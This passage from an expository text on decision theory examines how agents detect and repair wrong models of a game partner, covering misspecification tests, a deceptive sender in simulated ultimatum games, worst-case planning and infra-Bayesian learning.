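| Overrated by 0.13 | 0.74 | falls to the lowest value considered |

When the evaluator underrates ability, it overestimates b and assesses the person more closely. The person's response then has a larger effect on performance, so a smaller error in b is enough to explain the unexpectedly good results. When the evaluator overrates ability, it underestimates b and assesses less, so it needs a larger error in b to explain the disappointing results. If it overrates ability by more than 0.125, its estimate of b keeps falling until it reaches the lowest value the evaluator considers. A minimum level of assessment prevents this. If the level of assessment, h, can't fall below 0.4, an evaluator who overrates ability by 0.13 settles at an estimate of about 0.68.

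A rough formula applies when such feedback is gradual:

final error ≈ initial error ÷ (1 − k)

Here k is the fraction of an error that feeds back through the evidence it produces. If k is negative, as when the evaluator underrates ability, feedback shrinks the error. If k is between 0 and 1, the error grows to a limit, and if k reaches 1, it grows without limit. In the product example with an assumed spread of 0.99, k is 0.99, so the initial misreading of 0.008 grows to 0.8 and wipes out the product's entire reputation. When one buyer in ten judges quality directly, k falls to about 0.89 and the error stops growing at about 0.07. The learning agents whose cooperation collapsed in the noisy prisoner's dilemma also had positive feedback, because each counted the other's retaliation as new evidence of hostility.

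The formula doesn't apply when feedback can't affect the mistaken belief. The lender's error persists because she gets no new evidence, and a single loan could start to correct it. The agent that expects R, L has plenty of evidence, but its error persists until its model includes another possibility.

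## Can an agent detect that its model is wrong, and how should it act then?

A posterior only compares the listed types with one another, so a type that is alone on the list keeps a probability of 1 however badly it predicts. To find out whether even the most probable type predicts well, the observer has to compare that type's predictions with what the partner did.

Suppose the clumsy friend from the first example defects 12 times in 50 rounds. The observer then puts the odds that he is hostile at about 26 to 1. But a hostile partner, who defects half the time, would defect 12 times or fewer in about one game in 6,500. A friendly partner with a 5% slip rate would defect 12 times or more in about one game in 200,000. Neither type is a plausible source of this record, and an observer who looks only at the odds won't notice.

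### Testing a type during play

This check is easy because both types defect at a fixed rate. Albrecht and colleagues designed a test that also works for types whose probabilities change with the history. In each round, the observer draws a random action from the probabilities that the type gives. These draws build up an artificial record of what the partner might have done if the type were correct. The observer then scores the real and artificial records and averages the difference over all rounds so far:

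T = (1 ÷ t) × Σ [ z(real record to round τ) − z(artificial record to round τ) ]

Here t is the number of rounds, the sum runs over every round τ up to t, and z is the score. One possible score divides the type's probability for each observed action by its probability for the most likely action in that round, then averages the results. Under the friendly type, a cooperative move scores 1 and a defection scores 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05. A partner who matched the type would average 0.95, while the clumsy friend averages 0.76.

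The observer generates more artificial records, usually 50 in the experiments, and compares each with the original artificial one to learn how large a gap chance alone could produce. It fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the results and refits it as the game goes on. It then divides the curve's height at the real value of T by the curve's greatest height, and rejects the type if this ratio is below 0.01. The ratio approximates the usual p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme. For an ordinary bell curve, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0024, so the test rejects a type less readily than its threshold suggests.

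A single score can miss an obvious error. Under the hostile type, both moves have a probability of 50%, so every move scores 1 and the clumsy friend fits the type perfectly. Another score measures how much the partner's overall move frequencies overlap with the type's average predictions. The friend scores 0.75 on this, while a partner who really is hostile scores nearly 1. Albrecht and colleagues therefore average several scores.

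They also give a mathematical argument that if the type is correct, T's fluctuations eventually follow a normal distribution, which the fitted curve can match. The argument is incomplete because it treats the differences in successive rounds as independent, although the observer calculates them from overlapping records. The test depends less on this argument because the observer estimates the distribution from artificial records. But the result applies only when the type is correct, so it doesn't guarantee that the observer will reject a wrong one.

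In simulations of 10,000 rounds, partners chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with probabilities that did not depend on the observer's moves. With suitable scores, the test gave the right answer in close to 100% of rounds. These averages show little about short interactions, because a test that took 500 rounds to reject a wrong type and was right from then on would still be 95% accurate.

The test was less accurate in the 78 two-player games from the earlier experiments, where partners reacted to the observer. It generally accepted correct types but did not consistently reject wrong ones, because the observer's moves often never led to situations where the wrong type's predictions would have failed. For example, an observer that always cooperates can't discover that a partner it believes always cooperates is really a trigger type. Accuracy improved when the observer moved at random, but with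 a trigger partner a single random defection would end cooperation permanently.

The test also can't detect a wrong account of someone's goals if that account predicts their behavior correctly. For example, the account that the shopkeeper wants to keep the money but always chooses badly would pass every time, because it correctly predicts that she returns it.

### A partner who wants to be misread

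A partner who understands the observer's model can choose actions that lead the observer to a false conclusion. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to divide one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

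The receiver's list contains two kinds of sender. A simple sender starts by offering almost nothing and raises its offer only when the receiver rejects it, up to a limit. A random sender makes any offer with equal probability and ignores the receiver's replies. The receiver should therefore reject a simple sender's early offers to get higher ones, but accept any worthwhile offer from a random sender.

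A strategic sender, which reasons one level deeper, can predict how the receiver will interpret its offers. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a simple sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers to the minimum that the receiver will accept. The receiver keeps accepting because it thinks that rejection would have no effect.

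The low offers don't change the receiver's mind because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence. With eleven possible offers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 eleven times in a row as to make any other particular sequence of eleven offers. Yet it would offer 0.1 or less in eleven successive rounds only about once in 140 million attempts. The receiver doesn't use this second probability, because its posterior depends only on the probability of the exact sequence.

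A receiver that reasons one level deeper can recognise the trick and respond by rejecting low offers to make the sender think it has a high minimum. The sender then raises its offers. But this receiver expects strategic senders and does badly with simpler ones. It took an average of five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while the less sophisticated receiver took two.

It lost little from that delay, but much more with simple senders, whose very low opening offers didn't match the strategic sender it expected. It decided that they were random and accepted most of their offers, so they never had a reason to offer more. Its belief produced the evidence that sustained it, as in the self-confirming equilibria described earlier.

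Alon and colleagues present the deeper receiver as a model of paranoia, in which someone sees a plot behind innocent behaviour and loses as a result. The simulations support this only in part. The receiver is too slow to rule out a plot when the sender is random, but its large losses come from mistaking a simple sender for a random one that it can't influence, which is closer to helplessness than to suspicion.

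The results also depend on how consistently senders act on their preferences. In a version where senders' choices were much noisier, the deeper receiver attributed a random sender's offers to a strategic sender making unintended errors rather than to a deliberate trick. The researchers conclude that this kind of suspicion requires both unpredictable behaviour and a belief that it is intentional.

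### Noticing that no listed partner fits

An observer can't model a partner who reasons more deeply than it does, but it may still notice that something is wrong. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) adds two checks to the receiver in the ultimatum game. The title refers to the I-POMDP, the planning model with nested beliefs.

One check is whether the partner's record looks typical of a given type. The receiver simulates many records from that type and compresses each with gzip, a standard file-compression program. It then checks whether the real record's compressed size falls within the usual range for the simulated ones. A long run of identical offers compresses much further than a random sequence, so the impostor's record stands out. For the other check, the receiver compares its total earnings with what it would expect to earn from that type.

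A type that fails either check stays excluded for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has excluded every type, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a grim trigger, rejecting all further offers. This hurts the receiver too, but it can deter a sender that knows about the checks.

Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver can't avoid this problem completely, because to gain anything it must at some point behave differently from the type it imitates. Without the checks, the strategic sender kept 40 to 70% more than the receiver expected. With them, it had to vary its offers and include enough good ones to keep the receiver's earnings plausible, which narrowed the gap between sender and receiver. The sender with the higher minimum took part only when the checks were lenient. The deterrent works only if the sender knows about it, since a sender that didn't would set off the trigger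 and leave both with nothing.

The researchers also varied the two settings while pairing the receiver with a truly random sender. Under strict settings, the receiver rejected this sender even though it could have kept earning from the offers. If random offers average 0.5 and the receiver stops accepting them after four rounds, it loses about 4 of the 6 units it could have expected.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when deceivers are rare. Suppose 5% of partners are deceivers, and the checks catch 90% of them but also flag 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 partners, the observer will flag 45 deceivers and 95 honest partners, so only about a third of its alarms are correct. If a single failure permanently excludes a type, the risk of wrongly excluding the correct one grows with the length of the relationship. A correct type with an independent 1% chance of failing in each round would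 have a 63% chance of being excluded within 100 rounds.

An alarm shows only that no listed type fits the partner. Alon and colleagues assume this can happen only when the partner reasons at a depth the observer hasn't modelled. The clumsy friend fits neither type on his observer's list, so an observer making that assumption could treat him as a deceiver and punish him forever. The researchers acknowledge that a grim trigger is a poor response to accidents. A milder reply, such as a short pause in cooperation or a question, would do less harm after a false alarm but would also be a weaker deterrent.

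### What different repairs fix

If the observer has time, it can try to repair its model. The table shows how four changes affect its judgement of the clumsy friend, who slips in 25% of rounds. Each type on the list starts with the same probability.

| Change | Typical odds after 50 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 to 1 for hostile | near certainty of hostile |
| Temper the likelihood with an exponent of 0.2 | 2.6 to 1 for hostile | 12,000 to 1 for hostile |
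| Fade old evidence by 10% each round | 2.6 to 1 for hostile | 2.6 to 1 for hostile |
| Infer the slip rate, anywhere from 0 to 50% | 210 to 1 for friendly | near certainty of friendly |
| Add a friendly type that slips in 25% of rounds | 690 to 1 for friendly | near certainty of friendly |

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power below one. With an exponent of 0.2, the observer treats five rounds of evidence as one. After 50 rounds it still gives the friend a 28% chance of being friendly, so it may keep dealing with him and learn more. But the hostile type still fits the data best, so further evidence leads the observer to the same mistake, only more slowly. Tempering is more useful when the evidence is weaker than it looks, for example because several defections had a single cause. It also weakens correct conclusions. If the friend slipped in 20% of rounds, tempering would reduce the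 odds in his favour from 14:1 to 1.7:1.

Gradually discounting old evidence keeps the typical odds from growing, because the observer never has more than about ten rounds' worth of evidence. But the clumsy friend's character doesn't change, so the observer discards useful evidence without correcting the error. Its belief also swings widely, since each new defection still multiplies the odds of "hostile" by ten.

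Inferring the slip rate addresses the actual fault, which is that the observer considers the right intention but assumes the wrong slip rate for it. This works here because the hostile type's defection rate is fixed at one half. If the observer also let that rate vary over the same range, every record would be equally likely under both types and the odds would stay even. The observer would then need other evidence, such as how often the friend makes mistakes when he has nothing to gain from them.

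Adding a type with a 25% slip rate works even better, but only if someone thinks of it. A more general remedy is to add a type that learns from scratch, as Albrecht and colleagues suggest for traps. If this type counted the friend's moves, it would typically lead the hostile type by about 100 to 1 after 50 rounds, but counting moves wouldn't reveal his intentions.

After an alarm, an observer can always invent a type that fits the record so far, so it should test the new type on later rounds.

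### Planning against a set of models

When an observer has no good way to repair its model, or no time to do so, it can plan against a set of probability distributions instead of looking for a single correct one. It works out each plan's lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Game theorists call this maximin.

According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi used the term credal set for a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief. A convex set contains every mixture of any two distributions in it, so a set that contains defection rates of 5% and 50% for the next move must also contain 25%. The observer of the clumsy friend would have the true rate in its set without having considered that rate.

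It might still refuse to deal with him. Suppose an investment earns 0.5 points if he cooperates and loses 1 if he defects. At his true defection rate of 25%, investing would gain 0.125 points on average. But at 50%, the worst rate in the set, it would lose 0.25 on average, so the agent doesn't invest. The agent has avoided false certainty that he is hostile, but it still misses a profitable relationship.

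A learner can do better by considering several sets of possible partners, each defined by a limited claim. One set might contain every partner who cooperates at least 70% of the time as long as the learner does. This claim can be true of a partner whose full behaviour is far too complicated to model. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes even more limited hypotheses. In each situation, such a hypothesis covers only one recommended action and sets a minimum for a combination of that action's expected reward and what happens next.

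The drawback is a weaker standard of success. Researchers usually measure a learner's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have done. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* instead compares the learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, if the 70% claim is true, cooperating guarantees 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points per round. A learner that earned 2.1 points per round would meet this standard even if its partner always cooperated and it could have earned 3.

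### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism develops this approach into a general theory of learning and decision-making. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have worked on it since 2020, as part of a research programme on AI alignment. The agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and assumes the worst case where it doesn't.

An agent that recalculates the worst case after every observation can abandon a good plan. Suppose it has two models of a game and no probabilities for them. Under both models, the game has a 50% chance of ending at once. If the game continues, the agent can trust its partner or guard against him.

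| | Game ends at once | Trust | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Second model | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Before the game, planning to trust is worth 4.5 under the first model and 1.5 under the second, so its worst case is 1.5. The worst case of planning to guard is 0, so the agent plans to trust. If the game continues and the agent considers only what can still happen, the worst case is −1 for trusting and 0 for guarding, so the agent switches to guarding.

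*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian update avoids this. Each model has an extra number, the offset, which is the expected payoff from outcomes the agent has since ruled out. Here the first model has an offset of 5 and the second an offset of 0. The agent weights the payoffs that are still possible by their original probabilities, adds each model's offset, and gets 4.5 and 1.5 for trusting again. It therefore keeps to its plan. If the agent has a single model, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

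Aryal and colleagues tested a simple version of such an agent. It chose repeatedly between two options. One gave a point 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the option that gave points more often also had a small chance of a 1,000-point loss. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world. The table gives median regret, in points.

| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with the right prior | Bayesian agent that expects 1% risky worlds |
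|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the bottom row, the last two columns describe the same agent. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a very bad prior caused, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, choosing the worse option loses 0.4 points on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times. Going by these medians, caution would be worthwhile if more than about 6% of worlds were risky.

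The experiment doesn't test the problem that motivates the theory, which is that the truth may be missing from an agent's hypotheses. Both agents had the safe and risky worlds among their hypotheses, and the Bayesian agent failed because its prior was wrong. The other agent could handle only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and it hasn't yet faced a partner whose real behaviour lies outside every model it considers.

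Infra-Bayesian models can also describe a partner who predicts the agent's policy and responds to it, as the sender deterred by the grim trigger does. Aryal and colleagues tried this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize. Their agent left the smaller prize whenever the predictor was accurate enough to make this worthwhile. But the agent already knew the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn it.

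### Safe replies in games

In a game of pure conflict, an agent can protect itself without any model of its opponent. In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average whatever the other player does. Alon and colleagues recommend a worst-case reply of this kind when an agent in such a game detects signs that its model is wrong.

This protection prevents the player from exploiting a weakness. Suppose an opponent seems to show heads 70% of the time. A player who wins by matching would gain an average of 0.4 points per round by always showing heads, but would lose one point per round if the opponent were setting a trap and switched to tails. If the player shows heads 60% of the time instead, it gains only 0.08 points per round but can't lose more than 0.2 on average. The player can choose how much to risk based on how much it trusts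 its model.

In games where both sides can gain, an agent loses more by guarding against every possible partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent always defects, because defecting guarantees at least 1 point a round and cooperating may earn nothing. With a trigger partner, it earns 104 points in 100 rounds instead of the 300 it could earn by cooperating. Alon and colleagues therefore don't recommend the worst-case reply in such games.

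An agent that plans for the worst case can still cooperate if it has some reason to rule out the worst partners. If its partner cooperates in at least a share x of the rounds in which the agent cooperates, cooperating guarantees an average of at least 3x points per round. When x is above one third, this is more than the 1 point per round that constant defection guarantees. The agent doesn't need to know why its partner does or doesn't cooperate, but it does need evidence for that minimum share, which it can get only by cooperating for a while.
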